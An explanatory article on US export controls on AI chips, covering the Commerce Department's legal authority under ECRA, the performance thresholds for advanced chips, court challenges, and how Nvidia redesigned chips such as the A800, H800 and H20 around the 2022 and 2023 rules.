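# US export controls on AI chips: governing AI by executive rule without new statutes

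## What is an export control on a chip, and who decides?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or customers. The United States has long applied such controls to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it extended them to the chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered advanced computing chips and the items used to manufacture semiconductors. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately or on a set date, and the agency takes public comment afterwards.

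The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a licensing and enforcement agency inside the Commerce Department, is an unusual source of AI policy. It also administers the regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it was not created to judge AI models. Congress had passed no statute on AI chips, so BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a 2018 law that gives the President standing power over exports of dual-use goods. Yet few, if any, other US government actions on AI since 2022 have had as much force, because the controls determine who may buy the most powerful chips across a large part of the world.

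Much of the debate over chip export controls is about what authority the Commerce Department acts under, how quickly it can impose and withdraw a control, and whom the controls restrict in practice. Those restricted could be AI developers in China, foreign buyers of computing power in general, or the American companies that build the most capable models.

### Why chips

Training or running an AI model mainly involves multiplying matrices and vectors. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for games and other graphics, do many of these multiplications in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes them better suited to AI than ordinary central processors. A company training a large model links many thousands of GPUs together, and it needs many more to serve the finished model to customers.

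Chips are much easier to stop at a border than the other ingredients of AI. A server full of GPUs is heavy and expensive, and it has a seller, a carrier and a delivery address. Researchers publish their methods, and the US export regulations exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out. People can send data and software across the world in minutes.

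Few companies make such chips. Nvidia, an American firm worth about $4.5 trillion in early 2026, dominates their design. Its American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap in performance, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that this is not enough to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, is still better than theirs. Nvidia outsources the manufacture of its chips, mostly to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes them in Taiwan on production processes tailored to Nvidia's designs. Other firms then build the chips into servers.

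Even a chip for an American data centre is usually made abroad and imported. The controls therefore have to reach goods that foreign companies make in foreign countries, which is the main reason their legal rules are so complicated.

### From a chip to a licence

BIS writes its controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and can control an item only if it is "subject to the EAR". This covers everything physically in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few such as Iran and Cuba.

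A Taiwanese-made chip might escape all of these tests and still be covered by the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or tools. Under the version for advanced computing, a chip is subject to the EAR if the factory that made it, or a "major component" of that factory, is itself the product of specified US technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. This version sets no minimum share of American value, so one essential machine produced from the specified technology or software is enough. It applies to chips bound for any country.

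Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends first on its classification. BIS lists controlled items in the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a classification number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and electronic assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090.

Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends chiefly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power:

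TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it doesn't need doubling, and the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs about twice as fast, so the TPP is about the same. When the TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for "sparse" data, where the chip skips many of the zeros, but the formula uses only the dense figure.

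A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip that does the computing. Neither measure accounts for how much memory a chip can access or how fast it can access it, though Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that memory matters a great deal in AI. They also found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.43 years. A TPP threshold will therefore cover more of the product range each year unless BIS raises it.

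Once an item has its number, it needs a licence only if something about the transaction triggers the requirement. The simplest trigger is the destination. Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, includes China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters can avoid the requirement in those five countries if the seller files reports.

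The buyer's identity can also trigger a licence requirement. A seller needs a licence to supply controlled chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company takes delivery. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026 because companies had become unsure whether it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations to which sellers may not send specified items without a licence.

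An end-use control depends instead on what the buyer will do with the goods. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, requires a licence if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.

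The last step is the licence application, and its outcome depends largely on the review policy. BIS may apply a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant shows exceptional grounds, or it may review case by case, weighing each application on its facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" export. BIS can therefore close or open a market by changing the review policy, without changing the classification or the licence requirement.

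### One shipment to China, one to Texas

The regulations attach licences to movements of goods and knowledge, and their definitions are narrower than everyday usage.

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | Servers leave Texas for Malaysia |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | Servers leave Taiwan for China |
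| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A data centre in Malaysia sells its servers to a local rival |
| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An engineer in California shows controlled design files to a visitor from China |

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has two orders for the same machine, built around H100-class chips, one from a cloud company in Shanghai and the other from an AI developer in Texas.

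For the Shanghai order, the seller classifies the chips under 3A090 and the servers under 4A090. The foreign direct product rule makes both subject to the EAR, although no part of the deal takes place in the United States. Shipping them from Taiwan to China is a reexport, and China is in Group D:5, so the seller needs a licence before shipping anything. Routing the goods through a third country would not remove this requirement, because the EAR treats goods in transit as going to their final destination. Delivery to the buyer's subsidiary in Malaysia would also need a licence, because the subsidiary has a Chinese parent and, since November 2026, because the destination is Malaysia.

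How the application is reviewed depends heavily on its date. Until January 2026, the seller would have faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. The Congressional Research Service gives Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and AMD's MI325X as examples. The policy requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first, so a chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai has to cross the Pacific twice, and the second crossing is an export in the ordinary sense.

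The Texas order needs no licence. The servers are subject to the EAR, because the foreign direct product rule applies worldwide, but they are not leaving the United States, moving between foreign countries, or changing hands within one. That result follows from the regulations' definitions, whatever the size of the order; no clause exempts American buyers as such. The developer can later move the servers to another state freely, because the EAR does not count shipments between states as exports. Chips for American data centres are also exempt from the 25 per cent import tariff that President Trump placed on certain advanced chips in January 2026.

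The controls would apply to the Texas developer only if it sent the servers abroad or released controlled technology to a foreign employee or visitor. Otherwise, an American company can train any model it likes on as many chips as it can buy. This is an odd gap for a form of AI governance, because many of the companies that build the most capable models are American.

### Who decides

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described the formal chain of authority in a May 2026 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. ECRA gives the President power over exports and directs him to use it mainly through Commerce. Commerce, acting through BIS, maintains the control list and requires the licences. Commerce also has exclusive responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing the controls.

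In practice, the decision often comes from elsewhere in the executive branch. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the matching rule five weeks later. BIS's press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's staff for foreign and defence policy. ("Super intelligence" in that title means ordinary AI, because an executive order has substituted the term in official documents.) The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

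BIS can impose a control without publishing a rule by sending a single company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for named items and takes effect on receipt. For foreign-made goods under the direct product rules, only two senior BIS officials, or someone acting at their direction, can give this notice. They may give it orally if a signed written notice follows within two working days.

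## What law lets Commerce act without a new statute?

ECRA, the law behind these rules and letters, has no expiry date and exempts most of BIS's work from the procedures that slow other federal agencies. Earlier export laws contained a similar exemption, but they had expiry dates, and Congress let them lapse more than once.

### From emergency orders to a permanent law

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress passed its first comprehensive export control law in 1949. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, describes the law's background in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991). After World War II, Congress wanted to keep scarce goods at home, steer supplies to Europe under the Marshall Plan and deny the Eastern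 Bloc technology with military uses. It regarded the law as a temporary extension of wartime measures.

The last law in this series was the Export Administration Act of 1979. When it expired in September 1990, the President kept the controls in force by executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a President restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Export Administration Act lapsed for the last time on 20 August 2001. Three days earlier, the President had signed an order continuing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under IEEPA (Moloney 2025, *BIS Meets Loper Bright*).

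For the next 17 years, the US system for licensing civilian exports depended on a declared emergency. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, calls this a stopgap that Congress recognised as inadequate and deliberately replaced with ECRA. ECRA's savings clause (*50 U.S.C. § 4826*) kept every existing rule, order and licence in effect until someone changed it. BIS therefore did not have to rewrite its regulations in 2018, and its first chip rule, in 2022, amended regulations that predated ECRA.

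### What Congress delegated

ECRA gives the executive power over goods, over customers and over some of what Americans do abroad. The power over goods is the broadest. Section 4812 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether the shipper is American or foreign. Section 4813 requires Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, and Congress let the executive decide what belongs on it. BIS chose to list advanced chips and set the performance thresholds that define them.

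Section 4813 also requires Commerce to list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy, and to restrict exports to them. This requirement is the statutory basis of the Entity List. Congress tied it to the purposes in section 4811(2)(A), which are to stop weapons proliferation, destabilising build-ups of conventional arms, terrorism, dangerous military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure.

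Congress defined the power over Americans' conduct more narrowly. The President must control what "United States persons" do anywhere in the world, but only in relation to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress added "security" to the last item in December 2022. Neither chips nor AI is on the list. To use this power to stop an American engineer from servicing a foreign chip factory, BIS has to connect the work to one of the listed subjects, which it does not have to do to control the chip itself.

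Two clauses in the U.S. Code give BIS much of its freedom to act. Section 4813(a)(15) lets Commerce tell people that they need a licence "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation, which is the legal basis for is-informed letters. Section 4813(a)(16) lets it take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law, unless another law forbids it. These powers do not cover items that IEEPA puts off limits, such as "information or informational materials". Del Terzo notes that federal courts relied on that IEEPA exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

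Section 4811 also contains policy statements that look like limits on these powers. The executive is to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. It should use unilateral controls only to protect "specific" security and foreign policy interests. It must keep evaluating whether the controls damage American technological leadership, and the system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Under the final paragraph, the executive may use its authority only to further "all of the objectives" in the preceding ten paragraphs.

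Read literally, that last requirement would seem to rule out a chip control that protected national security but made American chipmakers less competitive. But ECRA's objectives conflict (the system must be predictable and must also adapt to new threats), and the statute leaves the executive to balance them. Its procedural exemption makes the result very hard to challenge.

### Why BIS can act quickly

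Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the important ones and wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This process often takes more than a year. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or as contrary to the statute.

Section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of the APA. Section 553 contains the notice-and-comment procedure, sections 554 to 559 mainly cover hearings and licensing decisions, and sections 701 to 706 provide for judicial review. BIS can therefore write a rule in private and make it binding on the day of publication. It may still ask for comments on an interim final rule, but the APA does not require it to.

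The exemption has gaps:

- **Publication.** Congress left out section 552, which requires agencies to publish generally applicable rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under that section, an agency cannot hold someone to an unpublished rule unless the person had actual notice of it. This is why BIS has to publish a control meant for everyone, while a letter can bind the company that receives it.
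- **Penalties.** The two exceptions that Congress wrote into section 4821(a) concern penalty proceedings, where companies keep the right to a formal hearing. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, argues that a company can also take a civil penalty or the loss of its export privileges to court. The clause Teter cites for this comes from ECRA's separate part on foreign boycotts, however, so it is weaker support in an ordinary chip case.
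- **Congress.** The President must notify one committee in each chamber before amending the EAR and explain why. The committees have no veto. The Congressional Review Act, under which Congress can disapprove an agency's rule, also still applies.

According to ACUS, Congress justified the exemption in 1949, long before chip controls, on the grounds that the law was temporary and closely related to foreign policy and national security. By 1991 ACUS thought that neither reason justified so broad an exemption, because the programme had lasted more than 40 years and the APA already had exceptions for military and foreign affairs functions. It recommended repeal. Exporters struggled to find out why Commerce had refused a licence or to predict its next decision. ACUS expected courts to give Commerce "great latitude" but thought they could still catch legal and factual errors.

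Congress did not take this advice. The old act's exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), was at least followed by a statement that Congress wanted public participation in export regulations "to the extent practicable". Section 4821 keeps the exemption but drops the statement.

### Five ways to change a control

BIS can change the controls through instruments that range from a formal regulation to a press release.

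| Instrument | Whom it binds | How soon | Publicity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Everyone dealing in the items it covers | On publication or a date BIS sets | Federal Register, plus advance notice to two congressional committees |
| Entity List change | Anyone supplying the listed organisation with items subject to the EAR | Usually on publication | The same, because the list is part of the EAR |
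| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | On receipt | None |
| Guidance | Nobody by itself; it explains how BIS reads existing rules | Immediately, in practice | No set form |
| Announced non-enforcement | BIS's own enforcement staff | On announcement | No set form in ECRA |

A change to the Entity List legally amends the regulations, but the decision resembles a verdict on one organisation. A committee from several agencies makes the decision. The regulations require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation is, or may become, involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. A listed company can petition for removal. Moloney criticises the process for long delays and for giving companies too little explanation.

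A letter is the quickest way to tighten a control. ECRA requires Commerce to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy, but that wording lets BIS judge what is appropriate, and a firm's competitors may not know it has received a letter.

Guidance is supposed to clarify obligations that already exist. The May 2026 guidance on companies with Chinese parents, for example, restated a requirement from 2023. Guidance can still change behaviour immediately, because a company that ignores it will struggle to argue later that it did not know the rule applied.

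Announced non-enforcement is the least formal. In May 2025 Commerce used a press release to say that it had told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Commerce later acknowledged to GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Companies that went ahead without the licences had the agency's word that it would not pursue them, but the legal requirement still existed. (GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have reported to Congress.)

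BIS can therefore relax a control informally for the whole industry with a press release, but to impose a new one it needs at least a letter, which applies only to the company it names.

### What happened when companies and states sued

Two appeals courts have considered how far judges can review the administration of ECRA. Neither case involved chips, but the reasoning in both would apply to a chip rule.

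The Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) was about computer files for 3D-printed guns. In January 2020 the State Department removed the files from its list of controlled munitions, and Commerce took over their regulation under ECRA. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day. They argued, among other things, that Commerce's final rule contained a provision on files posted online that had not been in the proposal, so nobody had had a chance to comment on it. A district judge thought the states would probably win and blocked the State Department's rule.

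The appeals court threw out the order by two votes to one and told the judge to dismiss the case. The APA's procedural requirements did not apply to the rule because Commerce had made it under ECRA. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and the APA normally gives that consent. The majority therefore also concluded that Congress, by exempting Commerce's actions under ECRA from the APA, had made them "in effect, judicially unreviewable". Judge Robert Whaley dissented, objecting that the result let the new system "escape appropriate oversight".

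A year later, the D.C. Circuit allowed slightly more judicial review in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, which the company denied. Changji argued that section 4813(a)(2) allows Commerce to list companies only for the security purposes in section 4811(2)(A), and that protecting human rights falls under section 4811(2)(D) instead.

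The court agreed that the company could not sue under the APA but held that it could still claim the agency had acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers. To win, a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded those powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. The court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

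Changji failed this test. The judges held that the catch-all power in section 4813(a)(16) comfortably covered human rights listings, since protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes and nothing in section 4813(a)(2) forbids such listings. Changji's lawyers had also conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list for human rights abusers. The court gave the executive extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs, and it refused to examine whether Commerce had enough evidence.

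*Changji* was an appeal over a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that the company was unlikely to succeed. The court's reading of the catch-all power is still the broadest from any appeals court. Teter considers it wrong, arguing that since Congress named the purposes for which Commerce must list companies, a general clause about "any other action" should not let Commerce add others. This seems a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't meet the court's test, which requires the challenger to find a prohibition, and Congress did not write one.

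The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the states had relied on the APA and the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether an ultra vires claim would survive. A chip company would still have good reason to sue in Washington, D.C., where the appeals court has expressly said that such a claim can.

The exemption in section 4821(a) kept Changji from making arguments that DJI, the Chinese drone maker, could make against a different blacklist. DJI challenged the Defense Department's decision to name it a "Chinese military company", arguing among other things that the department lacked evidence and had explained itself poorly. The law behind that list has no equivalent exemption. The D.C. Circuit (2026) affirmed part of the lower court's ruling against DJI, reversed part and sent the case back.

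### What a challenger can still argue

A chip company's best claim is probably that BIS has gone beyond the statute, most obviously with the foreign direct product rule. ECRA covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which Teter reads as jurisdiction that already existed and that BIS cannot enlarge by writing a new test into its regulations. Where a statute is ambiguous, American courts also prefer the interpretation that respects international law, which limits a country's power to regulate foreigners abroad. Teter argues that international law permits controls genuinely necessary for security but not controls used as leverage in trade negotiations. As evidence of such leverage, Teter cites BIS's rule extending the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, which the United States suspended for a year in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths.

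In April 2024 Congress itself applied a foreign direct product rule to Iran, in the No Technology for Terror Act, with essentially the same "major component" test that BIS uses. It seems more likely that Congress knew how BIS was using the mechanism and accepted it than that Congress legislated because it thought BIS lacked the power. Either way, it will be hard to persuade a court that ECRA clearly prohibits BIS from using such a rule.

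The constitutional claims are weaker still. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it hands over power. Courts rarely strike down a law on this ground, and ECRA's policy statements probably meet the standard, although they would do less to confine BIS if courts let it pursue any foreign policy goal whatever. A badly affected American company might claim that BIS had in effect taken its property without compensation. Teter thinks that such a claim is almost certainly premature, and success would bring money without removing the control. Changji also alleged a breach of due process, but the appeal did not turn on that claim. (Two firmer limits, ECRA's ban on licence fees and the Constitution's ban on export taxes, matter only when the government charges for permission to export.)

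Foreign governments have even fewer options. The United States no longer accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It has also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, so a losing party can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing it.

### Has the Supreme Court changed the odds?

Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made judges less willing to accept broad executive readings of statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Judges must now interpret such laws themselves.

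This helps a challenger to some extent. "National security" and "foreign policy" are vague terms, and BIS has relied on them to justify steadily broader controls. The Congressional Research Service suggests that *Loper Bright* may also call into question the deference courts have traditionally given the President under tariff statutes, and a similar argument could apply to export controls. In *Changji*, the D.C. Circuit described ultra vires review as more deferential than *Chevron*. Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, a court might reconsider how much deference to give.

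But *Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to actions under ECRA. The extra deference in *Changji* came from the executive's role in foreign affairs and the narrowness of ultra vires review, and *Loper Bright* did not abolish either. Moloney, who studied the Entity List, expects courts to keep upholding BIS's broad security determinations, but advises the government to give listed companies more facts and to cite the specific part of ECRA it relies on. That would be sensible in case a judge is less deferential.

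The second decision, the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), may be more important. Six justices held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation did not let President Trump impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress for actions of great economic and political significance. They rejected the government's argument that tariffs should be exempt from the doctrine because they involve foreign affairs.

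Del Terzo explains how this reasoning could threaten the chip controls. Congress has the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the President has no inherent authority to stop a private company from selling civilian goods abroad. The controls affect trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars and cover commercial products as well as military ones. ECRA's "foreign policy" purpose is also close to circular, since the President largely decides the country's foreign policy.

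The case for the government is stronger, mainly because of the text. The tariff dispute was about whether a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. In ECRA, Congress told the President to control exports, so the government doesn't have to stretch the text in the same way. Even IEEPA expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" exports, and the Court treated tariffs as different in kind from such powers. Del Terzo also accepts that advanced chips have military uses, which might let the President also rely on his own authority as commander in chief.

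Only three justices used the major questions doctrine. Three others reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs. So no majority yet supports using it against a law like ECRA.

The major questions doctrine also fits poorly with the only form of review that *Changji* leaves open, the ultra vires claim. The doctrine requires the government to show that Congress clearly authorised its action, but in an ultra vires case the challenger has to show that Congress clearly prohibited it. The companies that fought the tariffs did not have this problem, because Congress has given a specialised trade court jurisdiction over tariff disputes. Unless the Supreme Court relaxes the ultra vires test, an exporter could lose even with the better reading of ECRA.

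Even if BIS lost, the chips might remain under export controls, since the President could declare an emergency and return to IEEPA, as presidents did before 2018. Commerce might then have to work more slowly, because its rules based on IEEPA are not currently exempt from the APA, a former official told Export Compliance Daily for *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*. In March 2025, the State Department tried to exempt such rules by declaring that all control of cross-border trade is a "foreign affairs function", a category that the APA excuses from notice and comment. Trade lawyers interviewed for the same article thought the courts would decide whether the declaration had any effect.

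## How did the first chip rules work, and why were they rewritten?

BIS first restricted AI chips through an is-informed letter. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence, "effective immediately", to send its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The A100 was then Nvidia's main data-centre chip for AI. Servers containing either chip also needed a licence, according to Nvidia's filing on the letter, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*.

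The stated aim was to keep the chips away from military users. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced the letter to section 744.21 of the EAR, which concerns military buyers in China, Russia and a few other countries, and noted that BIS rarely sent such letters. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, the letter also covered future Nvidia chips that equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of the connections between chips. BIS used the same two measures in its first public rule, and they proved to be the rule's main weakness.

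McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that AMD had to stop exporting its best AI chip, the MI250, to China but could keep selling the older MI100 there. Nvidia estimated that up to $400 million of its own sales were at risk. The Commerce Department did not formally announce the controls, so the public learned of them when the two companies told investors, five days after Nvidia found out.

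### October 2022: two tests, and a chip had to meet both

Six weeks after the letter to Nvidia, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that applied to every seller. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers, for weapons design, military planning, intelligence and surveillance. It argued that controls on known military buyers were not enough, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell which goods would end up in military hands. BIS therefore controlled chips by their performance, regardless of the buyer in China, and reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial.

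The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, Americans' work for advanced chip factories in China, and goods for Chinese supercomputers. It tightened the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. In January 2023 BIS extended the controls to Macau.

ECRA has a separate procedure for new technologies that includes notice and comment. BIS declined to use it for the chipmaking equipment, citing the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the day BIS released the rule, and the chip controls followed on 21 October. BIS took comments afterwards and extended the comment deadline to 31 January 2023.

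A chip fell under the new entry, 3A090, only if it met two tests:

- **Computing power.** It scored 4,800 or more on an early version of total processing performance (TPP).
- **Links.** It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out ordinary working memory.

The link test made sense because chips training a large model together must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

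BIS seems to have based both thresholds on the A100. That chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, just above the first threshold. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the second threshold.

Fixed limits also suited the policy of the time. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had rejected the older practice of staying only a couple of generations ahead of rivals and wanted "as large a lead as possible". If the limit for China stays at the level of a 2020 chip while everyone else buys faster ones, the gap widens every year without a new rule.

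### How Nvidia got round the link test

Because BIS controlled only chips that met both tests, Nvidia could avoid the controls by making chips that failed one. It cut the speed of the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It also slowed the H100's links, which run at 900 gigabytes a second, to make the H800.

Neither change reduced the chip's computing power. The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold, and needed no licence under 3A090. The slower links did sacrifice some performance when many chips worked together, but BIS concluded that some chips its rule had not covered offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

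### October 2023: power and density

BIS released its revision on 17 October 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the link test and sorted chips by TPP and performance density, with the chip's area in square millimetres. (Only circuits made on modern processes count towards the area.) For data-centre chips going to China, the new bands worked like this:

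| Band | Which chips | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 | Get a licence, under a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to object |
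| Neither | Everything below these lines | Nothing under 3A090 |

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If a manufacturer cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 6.0, which puts it in the top band. A manufacturer can lower the density by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but the extra silicon is expensive.

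The revision also clarified how to calculate a chip's performance score. In 2022, BIS multiplied the chip's operations per second by the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so on a literal reading, counting the output could double a chip's score. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. BIS developed it with an advisory committee of technical experts after commenters complained that the old rule never defined an "operation".

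BIS told one commenter that it had kept the transfer-rate test in the revised 3A090, but the entry contains no such test.

The rules were looser for gaming hardware. A chip that its maker did not design or market for data centres fell outside 3A090 if its TPP was below 4,800, and above that threshold it could go to China after the same 25-day notice. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeded the threshold, and Nvidia (2023) listed it among the affected products, along with the A800 and H800.

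The revision also covered many more countries. Sellers now needed a licence to export the top chips to Country Groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5, except to close partners of the United States. The additions included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS worried about resale to China but generally presumed it would approve these applications.

BIS had given companies 30 days to prepare. Six days into that period, on 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. Nvidia had been trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the rules began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). BIS was aware of this risk and, in the same rule, told commenters that a six-month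 delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

### The H20

Nvidia now needed a chip that stayed below two thresholds at once. It responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The chip's TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 at which the first half of 3A090.b begins.

The second half of 3A090.b starts at a TPP of only 1,600, so the H20's density also had to be below 3.2. The H20 has the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, and dividing its TPP of 2,368 by that area gives a density of about 2.9. Exporting a chip with the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have required notice to BIS.

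| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Controlled in 2022? | Controlled in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

With the link test gone, Nvidia gave the H20 the full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second. Neither TPP nor density measures memory, so Nvidia could also give the chip more and faster memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes against 80. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating. The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power and was poor for training, but it was much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

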